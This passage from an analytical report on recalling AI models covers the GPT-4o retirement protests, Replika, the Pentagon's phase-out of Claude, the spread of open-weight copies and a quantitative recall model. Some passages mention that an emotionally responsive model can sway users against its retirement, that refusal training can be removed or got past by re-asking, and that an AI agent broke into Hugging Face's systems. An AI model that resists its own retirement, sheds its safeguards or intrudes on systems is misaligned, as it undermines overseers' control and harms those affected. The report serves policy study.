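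People can also become attached to something they don't own. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

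OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative projects, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model again, and did so on 13 February. It said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

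The 0.1% figure understates how many people the withdrawals affected. It covers only those still using GPT-4o six months after GPT-5 became the default, whereas the August removal affected everyone who had been using GPT-4o. It also appears to be a share of all users, although only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users is 100,000 people.

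### Studies of GPT-4o and Replika users

Researchers have studied the GPT-4o protest mainly by reading what people posted online. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorted 1,482 posts by theme. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed personal attachment, such as treating the model as a companion. In 93 (6%), they expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building routines around its answers, and one described losing it without notice as "a huge blow to business". Others were angry mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice.

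*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a much larger collection of posts, about 57,400 of which the researchers could classify. Around 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Collective action accounted for 11%, and users' rights and AI governance for 10%. Another theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice users got and whether the replacement was ready. Much of the discussion was therefore about the company's conduct, which OpenAI could have improved without keeping the model.

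Neither study can show what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o. Both counted posts, so a few prolific people may have had a large influence on the results. Users who were happy with GPT-5 also had little reason to post.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an exploratory study of the first reactions in different languages, argues that attachment makes people resist a model's removal. It also suggests that regulators have limited time to control a model's behaviour before attachment becomes widespread. That may be true of quick withdrawals, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later, so the chance to act isn't necessarily lost permanently.

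Attachment would be a bigger problem if the trait people liked was also the dangerous one. OpenAI had already rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can influence its users to oppose its retirement. The users best placed to report harm might then defend the model instead.

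There is also evidence from Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika's owner, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, although the order covered only Italy. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to their original companions.

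*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the sudden change as a natural experiment. Users kept their accounts, but some concluded that the companion was no longer the same entity. These users were more likely to mourn the old companion and to think less of the new version. Because a change in behaviour was itself a loss for some users, a developer planning a recall can't assume that a partial restriction would upset people less than a shutdown.

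An earlier Replika update, in December 2020, wiped the app's history with its users. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examined posts on the app's Reddit forum and found that people responded with grief rather than irritation. Complaints about lost continuity formed the smallest category, with 866 records, but the paper describes them as arguably the most emotionally painful.

### Distress, protest and evasion

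These studies measure distress and protest, but mostly not what people do to keep using a model after its withdrawal. High distress doesn't by itself imply low compliance, because someone can be very upset about losing a chatbot and still accept it. People who feel no attachment may also evade a withdrawal for convenience, as some Italians seem to have done by using tools that disguised their location when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

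*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to get round the model's retirement by making their own versions shortly before the deadline. A home-made version might copy GPT-4o's style by feeding old conversations to a different model. OpenAI had left GPT-4o in its API, so a user with some technical skill could presumably also have built an app that used the original model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people did either, or for how long.

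Users of a hosted model can't keep the original version unless the provider agrees, so they have to pressure it. This worked on OpenAI within a day and on Luka within weeks. Both companies still had the earlier version and were free to offer it again. A government order makes such a reversal harder, because the company would need permission, as Anthropic did before it could bring back Fable 5.

Someone with their own copy of a model can quietly keep the file without having to persuade anybody to let them use it. A recall of such copies might therefore provoke fewer protests than the retirement of GPT-4o while removing a much smaller share of use, and a regulator would be wrong to treat the lack of protest as compliance.

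### Removing Claude from American defence work

An organisation may be slow to give up a model even if nobody there is attached to it, because other software may rely on the model, staff may have to learn a new one, and there may be no good substitute. The US Department of Defense ran into all these problems in 2026 when it tried to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the deadline later changed.

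| Date in 2026 | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells its contractors to finish early | 1 September |

Paperwork took up part of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The technical work was also slow to start. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

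One of the hardest systems to change was Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and choosing targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that people had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude's coding tool. A different model may respond differently to the same prompt, so engineers have to retest each workflow and rewrite some.

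As with Log4j, contractors could find it hard even to list where they used Claude, because software they had bought might rely on it. The laboratory's contractors had until 1 August to report their uses. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, quotes a contracts lawyer who thought firms would also struggle to be sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

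Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, six and a half months after the ban (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven had switched completely months earlier, and he expected the remaining work to move by the end of September. The estimate is rough, and Michael was defending the policy when he gave it. It leaves out contractors and unclassified systems, and he didn't explain whether it counted systems, users or requests.

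The department's March memo also let a unit apply to keep Claude if its work was critical to national security operations and it had no viable alternative. The unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risks, and only the chief information officer could approve it, according to CBS News. The lawyer whom Alper quotes expected a flurry of requests. There seems to be no public figure for how many the department granted.

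At least one important user apparently kept using Anthropic's AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One source said the model was being used more widely in the department. Axios doesn't say whether these users had exemptions. Few other models were as good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the agency may have had no real substitute.

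For more ordinary work, substitutes existed but weren't easy to arrange. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Michael later claimed that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is more about platforms than models.

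A safety recall may be more disruptive than this case suggests. Claude kept working while the Pentagon replaced it, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael describing a fear that the software might stop during an operation and leave people at risk. But staff who believed that a model was dangerous might have replaced it faster. Many had no such reason to hurry, and until an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, a judge might still have made the department reverse the work (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

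### Measures that might reduce resistance

No published trial seems to have compared users who got a particular kind of help during a withdrawal with users who didn't. The case for each of the following measures therefore rests on a few uncontrolled examples or on common sense.

GPT-4o offers some evidence that *notice* helps. OpenAI withdrew the model with no real warning in August 2025 and backed down within a day. In 2026 it gave 15 days' warning and carried out the retirement. But by then users had had six months to get used to GPT-5, and far fewer still relied on GPT-4o, so the notice may have made little difference. Organisations need more than two weeks, as the Pentagon's experience shows. If a model is dangerous, however, a long notice period leaves it in use and gives anyone who can copy the weights time to do so.

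A *close replacement* probably helps more. OpenAI waited until it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm before going ahead with the second retirement. But its evidence that people had moved on is weak, because many people use whichever model is the default. A company also can't easily tell whether a replacement is close enough. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the complaint and concluded that the difference was not in the models' empathy. A replacement could therefore match the old model on the developer's tests and still not satisfy the people who miss it.

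Organisations can prepare a replacement before they need one. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. A bank that regularly runs part of its work on a second model would know which prompts fail on it and could switch faster, but it would have to do extra testing every year, even if no recall ever happened. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI offers a milder form of help by letting business and education customers temporarily turn some older models back on, which is useful only if those models are safe.

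Exporting personal data would let people take their conversations, settings and prompts to another service. The grief over Replika's 2020 update suggests that people value this history, but it doesn't show that getting it back would make up for the loss. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of withdrawals during a change of regulation in China, cites earlier research by Lee and colleagues in which participants doubted whether transferring a companion preserved its identity. Export seems more promising for people who used a model for work, since a saved prompt is still useful even if it needs small changes for the new model. Nobody has tested whether export makes either group less likely to resist withdrawal.

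*Keeping the old weights in storage* is even less certain to help. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Users may find a retirement easier to accept if it isn't permanent, and a company that later finds a way to fix the model can restore it. But users who know the company still has the weights also have a reason to keep campaigning for the model's return. The company would also have to guard the stored copy of a dangerous model against theft.

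Treating people respectfully takes few resources. New Zealand's police made a serious effort to do so, and OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 announcement that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people. Neither example shows that courtesy increased compliance, but it is still worth offering because people who feel insulted may stop reading a company's messages, including the one that explains why the model is dangerous.

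## Released model weights, their copies and their derivatives

A company that keeps a retired model's weights private can still decide who uses the model, but if it publishes them, everyone who downloads the weights can decide who uses their copy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can recall weights after release.

Removing released weights may still stop much of their use, even if copies of the files remain. Many people get open-weight models through a few websites and hosting companies, which could stop supplying them.

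### How one file becomes many

Microsoft released its speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The model turns text into recordings of up to 90 minutes, and it has since gone through most of the usual steps for a popular open model.

The first step is *downloading*. A person can save the files by hand, but usually someone runs a script that names the model, and a program fetches the files from Hugging Face, the main public website for model weights. *Mirroring* means uploading the same files to another account or website, or sharing them by torrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly between their computers. Some people mirror models before anyone threatens to remove them. A Hugging Face account named *backups* holds copies of other developers' models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1.

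*Compression* stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, the Hugging Face user cstr offers the larger version of VibeVoice at about 18 GB in full precision and about 11 GB in a high-quality compressed form. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training. Users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these models, an average of 2.4 each, and three accounts had produced 52% of the copies.

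*Further training* adjusts the weights using new examples. This often produces a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the original model. *Merging* combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. A *hosting company* can load any of these versions onto its servers and sell access.

People can repeat and combine these steps. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of Hugging Face downloads are of models altered at least twice. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) calculates that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen, compared with 11% on Meta's Llama. Its count excludes compressed copies and derivatives whose uploaders didn't name the parent model.

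A recall would have to cover these derivatives as well as exact copies, because training a model further on legal documents, for example, might leave dangerous knowledge of chemistry intact. Testing 100,000 derivatives would take a long time, but removing them all without testing would also remove many harmless ones.

### Why a download count is not a count of holders

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss open-weight models, in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand give a total of 37.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, or about 4 million a month since release.

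These figures count requests to Hugging Face's file server, including those from automated programs, so millions of downloads don't mean that millions of people have the model. If a company's testing system fetches the model 50 times a day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month but only one holder. People can also inflate the count on purpose. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number its creators had probably faked.

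Download counts can also understate how widely a model has spread. A company may download it once and install it on hundreds of servers, and a cloud provider may serve thousands of customers from its own stored copy. The counts exclude copies that people pass on by torrent or hard drive, and downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

Even ignoring private copying, the number of holders depends on guesses. If automated systems made 90% of the 37.8 million downloads and each remaining user downloaded the model twice, there would be 1.89 million holders. If the automated share were 99.9% and each remaining user downloaded it ten times, there would be 3,780. The first estimate is 500 times the second, a much wider range than that of the police estimates of the number of banned guns in New Zealand.

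### What happened when developers removed their models

The best-known early case is the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the online forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub over a program that downloaded the leaked files. The notices could get individual pages removed, but no central website held the torrent's files. By mid-March, a programmer had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for download.

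In August 2024, Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its original page on Hugging Face, almost two years after publishing it. Runway didn't explain why. Volunteers posted a copy on the same website within days, but programs that looked for the model at its old address stopped working until someone entered the new one. Deleting a model's page is therefore more likely to disrupt users whose programs download the model afresh each time, because those programs fail immediately.

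Removing a model quickly doesn't reliably prevent copying. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported the following week that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

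Microsoft's VibeVoice model was public for about ten days. On 5 September 2025 the company announced that it had removed the code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". By then the GitHub group vibevoice-community (2025) had a backup online, which it dates to 4 September, after the original had disappeared. The group has since added unofficial code for training the model further, and a compressed version by cstr later showed 1,890 downloads in a month.

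Microsoft also had less legal power over copies of VibeVoice than Meta had over copies of LLaMA. It had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work. According to the Hugging Face page *vibevoice-models*, which offers a copy of the larger version, this licence still covers the released weights. Meta had shared LLaMA under a restrictive research licence, so it at least had grounds to object when others published it. A developer that wants to be able to send takedown notices has to choose a licence that restricts redistribution.

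The largest removal involved many small models. In May 2025 the image-model website Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after payment companies objected to the pornography that users made with them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had flagged 33,804 of 221,304 files on the site as imitations of real people. Users organised an archive in the short period Civitai allowed before deletion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models and that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face by July.

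About 10% of the deleted models had reappeared on one major website within roughly two months. The share that survived somewhere was probably higher, because people also kept private copies and used other sites. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan about two months after the ban. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 63% of the models forum users shared through one archive had at some point vanished from their original site but could still be downloaded. This is not the survival rate of deleted models, because the archive exists to preserve them and people don't share links to files that have been lost.

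The unsigned page 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* describes users sharing mirrors after Microsoft took down a family of image models in 2026. But the known cases probably exaggerate how well copies survive, since journalists rarely write about an obscure model that disappears completely. Some of the other 45,000 Civitai models may have no surviving copies. Far more people would be willing to keep a copy of a powerful general-purpose model, so it is more likely to survive removal, as LLaMA and VibeVoice did.

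### Copies that exist and copies that people use

None of these cases includes a measurement of the model's use before and after its removal. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from a platform creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users" but doesn't stop motivated ones. That is plausible, since a casual user may give up when the usual link fails instead of looking for a torrent, as a motivated user would.

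Hugging Face could make copies harder to find than it did after the Civitai ban. People hid the re-uploaded models under names such as "Test model", but renaming a file doesn't change its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Checking every upload against the hashes of recalled files would catch exact copies but miss compressed or retrained versions, which have different hashes.

Removal should also be easier because three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Hugging Face could remove those copies by acting against the three accounts. One of them, which had made 936 of the copies, has since disappeared from the site. But 10a Labs warns that separate accounts and websites often hold copies of the same model, so removing half of the files could leave well over half of the models available.

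Hosting companies can also cut use of a released model, and OpenRouter's data on the requests it forwards shows how fast hosted use can change. Lambert and Brand report that MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic by January 2026 without a comparable number of downloads. If a few companies carried most of that traffic, they could have stopped most of the model's use within hours.

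Meta's Llama models, by contrast, made up 37.4% of this traffic in January 2025, but by August none was among the ten busiest models, the only ones the monthly figures cover. Yet Llama's downloads rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Automated systems may have made many of those downloads, but the downloads suggest that people can keep running a model themselves long after it has become unimportant to hosting companies.

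Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much open-weight use goes through hosting companies and how much comes from self-run copies. OpenRouter's data cover only the hosted requests that pass through its service. A company that runs a model on its own servers has no reason to report how often it uses it.

Hardware limits who can run the largest models without a host. The memory that the weights need is roughly

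memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter here is one weight, and compressed models often store each weight in about 4 bits. The table shows the formula's results for models of different sizes, along with Lambert and Brand's download totals up to 23 May 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2 billion | 1 GB | 206.8 million |
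| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 4 GB | 152.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 24.7 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 24.8 million |

An ordinary laptop can hold either of the two smallest models. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs five, which leaves a little memory for its calculations. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Hardware therefore hardly restricts most of what people download, but it does restrict the most capable models.

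Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models need powerful hardware. But hardware is a weaker barrier than it looks, because anyone with a credit card can rent a suitable server for perhaps tens of dollars an hour. Cloud companies could refuse to run a recalled model, but they don't normally inspect the files that customers load onto rented machines.

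A smaller model can also learn some of a large model's abilities from its answers. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model in the table on R1's answers, and people have downloaded it almost as often as R1. It is less capable than R1 but needs about a twentieth of the memory. DeepSeek started with Qwen's weights, so a search for altered versions of R1's weights would miss it.

### Measures that could make a later recall easier

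Developers can prepare for a recall before they publish, and websites can help trace copies afterwards.

| Measure | What it adds to reach | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Contact details for the first recipients | Identify people who got a copy from them |
| Staged release | A period when the developer can still cut off most or all users | Retrieve the weights after the final stage |
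| Watermark in the weights | Evidence of where a discovered copy came from | Find a hidden copy or switch it off |
| Provenance tracing | A list of likely derivatives on public websites | See private copies |

With a *gated download*, people have to identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the weights. If the recipients are a few hundred universities and businesses, the developer can contact each one and ask for written confirmation of deletion. However, Meta had approved LLaMA's recipients, and a single leak still gave the model to people who had never applied. If the developer checks identities loosely, some of the names on its list of recipients will also be false.

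*Staged release* gives a developer time to find faults while it can still withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write their framework. Security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and the company then widened access and offered it through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging wouldn't have helped with a danger that appeared a year later, when users had connected the model to new tools. But some faults appear within days of wide use, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and a period of API-only access would catch many of those.

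Some technical schemes would let a developer keep control of a released model indefinitely. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that a downloaded copy wouldn't work without a connection, tie the weights to approved hardware, or encrypt them so that users could run the model but not read it. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. A model with any of these controls is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

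A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or an individual copy of it. If each gated recipient got a slightly different version, an investigator who found a leaked copy might be able to tell who had leaked it. That could discourage leaks by businesses with a reputation to protect. According to Casper and colleagues, compression, further training and merging can make watermarks in a model's output undetectable. Some marks in the weights are harder to remove, but they don't carry over to a new model trained on the old one's answers.

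*Provenance tracing* compares the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues say a single comparison takes little computation, but they consider it impractical to chart every relationship on Hugging Face with present methods. A recall would be easier because it would only require checking the recalled model against the others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 2 million models on the site, so a recall would take about 2 million comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 2 trillion. Hugging Face could start with models whose uploaders named the recalled model as a parent, then check others of the same design. Current methods still work less well on merged models and on models trained on another model's answers.

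Few developers report using these measures. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and none mentioned staged release or provenance techniques for safety. Some developers may have used them without saying so, but it is reasonable to assume that for most popular models nobody has prepared for a recall.

Staged release is the most valuable of the four measures because the developer can withdraw the model almost completely during the staged period. Gating would help most with models that the developer never intends to publish openly. Watermarks and tracing would mainly help websites and hosts find what they should remove, which could reduce casual use considerably.

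### The case for a release that nobody can undo

Many supporters of open models regard permanent availability as an advantage. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls out with a government. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 made the risk of losing access much more concrete for users outside the United States. A business with its own copy of a comparable model wouldn't have lost it that night.

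Published weights also let outsiders examine a model more thoroughly. Tse and colleagues explain that some research into how models work requires access to the weights, which an API doesn't provide. Independent researchers can check a developer's safety claims, look for hidden faults and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. Companies can also process confidential records without sending them to a provider, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer had no commercial reason to improve for them.

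Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems in July. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's requests for help analysing its logs, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2. A hosted provider could solve this problem by giving trusted security teams fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but those teams would then depend on the provider's approval.

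These benefits probably outweigh the loss of a recall option for most models. Being unable to recall a new open model matters little if it is no more dangerous than several that people already have. Bengio and colleagues caution that this comparison can mislead when developers repeat it, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Protecting users from a provider's off-switch is a much weaker reason to release a model's weights if the model could help a small group cause mass casualties. The release would keep the provider from shutting off a hospital's copy, but it would also keep the provider from shutting off the copy of a group planning an attack. No known technique protects users from an unjustified recall while still allowing a justified one to reach every copy. A developer therefore has to be confident, before releasing such a model, that it will never need to recall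 it.

Testing can make that judgement better informed. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions for harmful uses to see how dangerous someone else could make them, and reported that these versions didn't reach its threshold for high risk. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Developers of open models can also learn from how people misuse hosted ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so an open developer has some months to observe a hosted model of similar ability before deciding whether to publish its own.

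## An estimate for each way of deploying AI

Developers often supply a model through several routes, and a recall works much better on some than on others. To estimate how much of a model's use a recall would end, one can work out the result for each route and add the results together. The *withdrawn share*, W, is

W = sum over all routes of (share of use × reach × compliance)

Suppose customers' own servers account for 10% of a model's use. If the developer can contact the customers behind 80% of that use, and those customers stop three-quarters of their use, this route adds 6 percentage points to W (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75).

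Nobody seems to have published such figures for AI, so the ranges in the table are original estimates based on the cases already described. They show how much use would have stopped six months after a recall began, assuming the developer cooperates. Each percentage is the reach multiplied by the compliance, both shown after it.

| Where the model runs | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | 95% (1 × 0.95) | 100% (1 × 1) | 100% (1 × 1) |
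| Other companies' servers | 54% (0.9 × 0.6) | 86% (0.9 × 0.95) | 99% (1 × 0.99) |
| Customers' own servers and devices | 30% (0.6 × 0.5) | 67% (0.95 × 0.7) | 97% (0.99 × 0.98) |
| Copies the public downloaded | 1% (0.05 × 0.2) | 12% (0.3 × 0.4) | 35% (0.5 × 0.7) |

The figures for the maker's servers are the best supported, since Anthropic ended nearly all public access to Fable 5 within five hours of the written order. The low figure allows for an order that doesn't cover everything, such as an earlier version of the model, though the size of that allowance is a judgement.

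For other companies' servers, the high figure also comes from the Fable 5 suspension, when Anthropic's cloud partners cut off access too. The low and central figures are judgements. In the low case, hosts that account for 40% of the use the recall reaches refuse to act, perhaps because their own government tells them to. That is more likely with an open-weight model, because hosts don't need the developer's permission to run it. A recall that named only the original model could also miss customised versions. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the hosting company Fireworks gets more than 95% of its traffic from models specialised on customers' own data.

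The range for customers' servers and devices is wide because it covers both phones and company servers. A model built into a phone should come near the top of the range, since 97% of Galaxy Note 7 phones were returned. The central figure matches the 67% of recorded military-style guns that New Zealand's police collected from owners they could telephone and pay. The low figure is a judgement about servers whose owners depend on the model or have lost track of it. About half of the servers with the Heartbleed fault still had it after two months, although the fix was free and nobody wanted to keep the fault.

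The estimates for downloaded copies are based almost entirely on judgement. American consumers corrected about 4% of recalled products that cost under $20, and 6% of products whose makers relied on a press release. The central estimate for AI is higher because people can delete a file without packaging anything or going to a shop, and because some programs download the model each time they run and would fail if its page were removed. But people who have kept a model usually want it, so the true figure could easily be lower.

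### A recall that ends 91% of use

Suppose a model gets 80% of its use through its maker, 12% through other hosting companies and 8% from copies that people run themselves. These shares are invented. With the central rates for maker-hosted, other-hosted and downloaded models, the recall ends 91% of use:

(0.80 × 1 × 1) + (0.12 × 0.9 × 0.95) + (0.08 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.912

The estimate is 83% with the low rates and 95% with the high rates. The range is narrow because most of the use is on servers the maker controls.

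Real figures for each deployment method's share of AI use are hard to find, and they depend on what is counted. Vercel (2026), whose gateway passes developers' requests to many companies' models, reports that open-weight models processed 29% of its tokens (small chunks of text) in June 2026 but accounted for just under 4% of spending. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten busiest models in August on OpenRouter, another such gateway, had open weights. But the investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5% to 10% of the world's tokens, and says that start-ups and early experiments make up an unusually large part of its traffic.

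None of these figures includes copies that users run themselves. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves. If so, much of the growth will go to hosting companies, where a recall has a reasonable chance of working.

### When dangerous use is spread differently

The calculation so far counts a request for a recipe the same as a request for help with an attack. When a model is recalled because it can help attackers, the share of dangerous use that stops matters more than the share of all use that stops. Suppose only 10% of dangerous use goes through the maker, 30% through other hosting companies and 60% through self-run copies.

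| Where the model runs | Share of all use | Removed by recall | Share of dangerous use | Removed by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | 80% | 80 points | 10% | 10 points |
| Other companies' servers | 12% | 10 points | 30% | 26 points |
| Self-run copies | 8% | 1 point | 60% | 7 points |
| Total | 100% | 91% | 100% | 43% |

The same recall, with the same reach and compliance on every route, ends 91% of all use but only 43% of dangerous use. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that nine-tenths of use had stopped while most of the dangerous use continued. With the low and high rates, the recall ends 26% and 61% of dangerous use.

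There are good reasons to expect dangerous use to be spread this way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access. A person who runs a model privately avoids all three. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's hacking tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

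But the most capable models are usually hosted, and some attackers lack the equipment or skill to run a large model themselves. If dangerous use were split 40%, 30% and 30%, the recall would end 69% of it. Nobody has measured the split for any model. Companies can count the misuse they detect on their own servers, but they can't see what people do with private copies.

### When one surviving copy is enough

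Even a 99% reduction in dangerous use may not be enough for some dangers. If one person with the model could cause mass casualties, a government would want to know the chance that no copy survives. Suppose 1,000 people hold copies, and each independently deletes theirs with the same probability.

| Chance that each holder deletes | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
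| 95% | 50 | Practically nil |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle row comes from multiplying 0.999 by itself 1,000 times. Australia announced a 99.9% completion rate for its Takata recall. A recall of model weights could match that rate and still be more likely than not to leave a copy behind.

Holders wouldn't decide entirely independently. Many might follow the advice of one trusted organisation. If all 1,000 did, and there was a 95% chance that it advised them to delete, there would be a 95% chance that no copy survived. Shared habits can also make copies more likely to survive, for example if many companies use the same backup software, which automatically keeps deleted files. Announcing a withdrawal can also prompt people to make new copies, as happened when Civitai gave users a short period before deleting their models.

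Holders would also differ in how willing they are to delete the file. If ten of the 1,000 are enthusiasts who are as likely to keep it as to delete it, the chance of a complete recall is about 1 in 1,000, even if the other 990 all comply. Someone who wants the model for an attack would ignore the recall.

Unlike a gun that escapes a buyback, a model file that survives a recall can be copied. If the number of copies doubled every week, one surviving file would become about 1,000 in ten weeks. People already copy models on a large scale. 10a Labs counted thousands of compressed copies on Hugging Face.

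Reducing the number of copies still helps if attackers have to search for one, because a rare file takes longer to find and a larger share of the people offering it may be scammers or police. But once 1,000 unidentified people have downloaded the model, a recall can't give reasonable assurance that nobody still has it.

### Switching to another model

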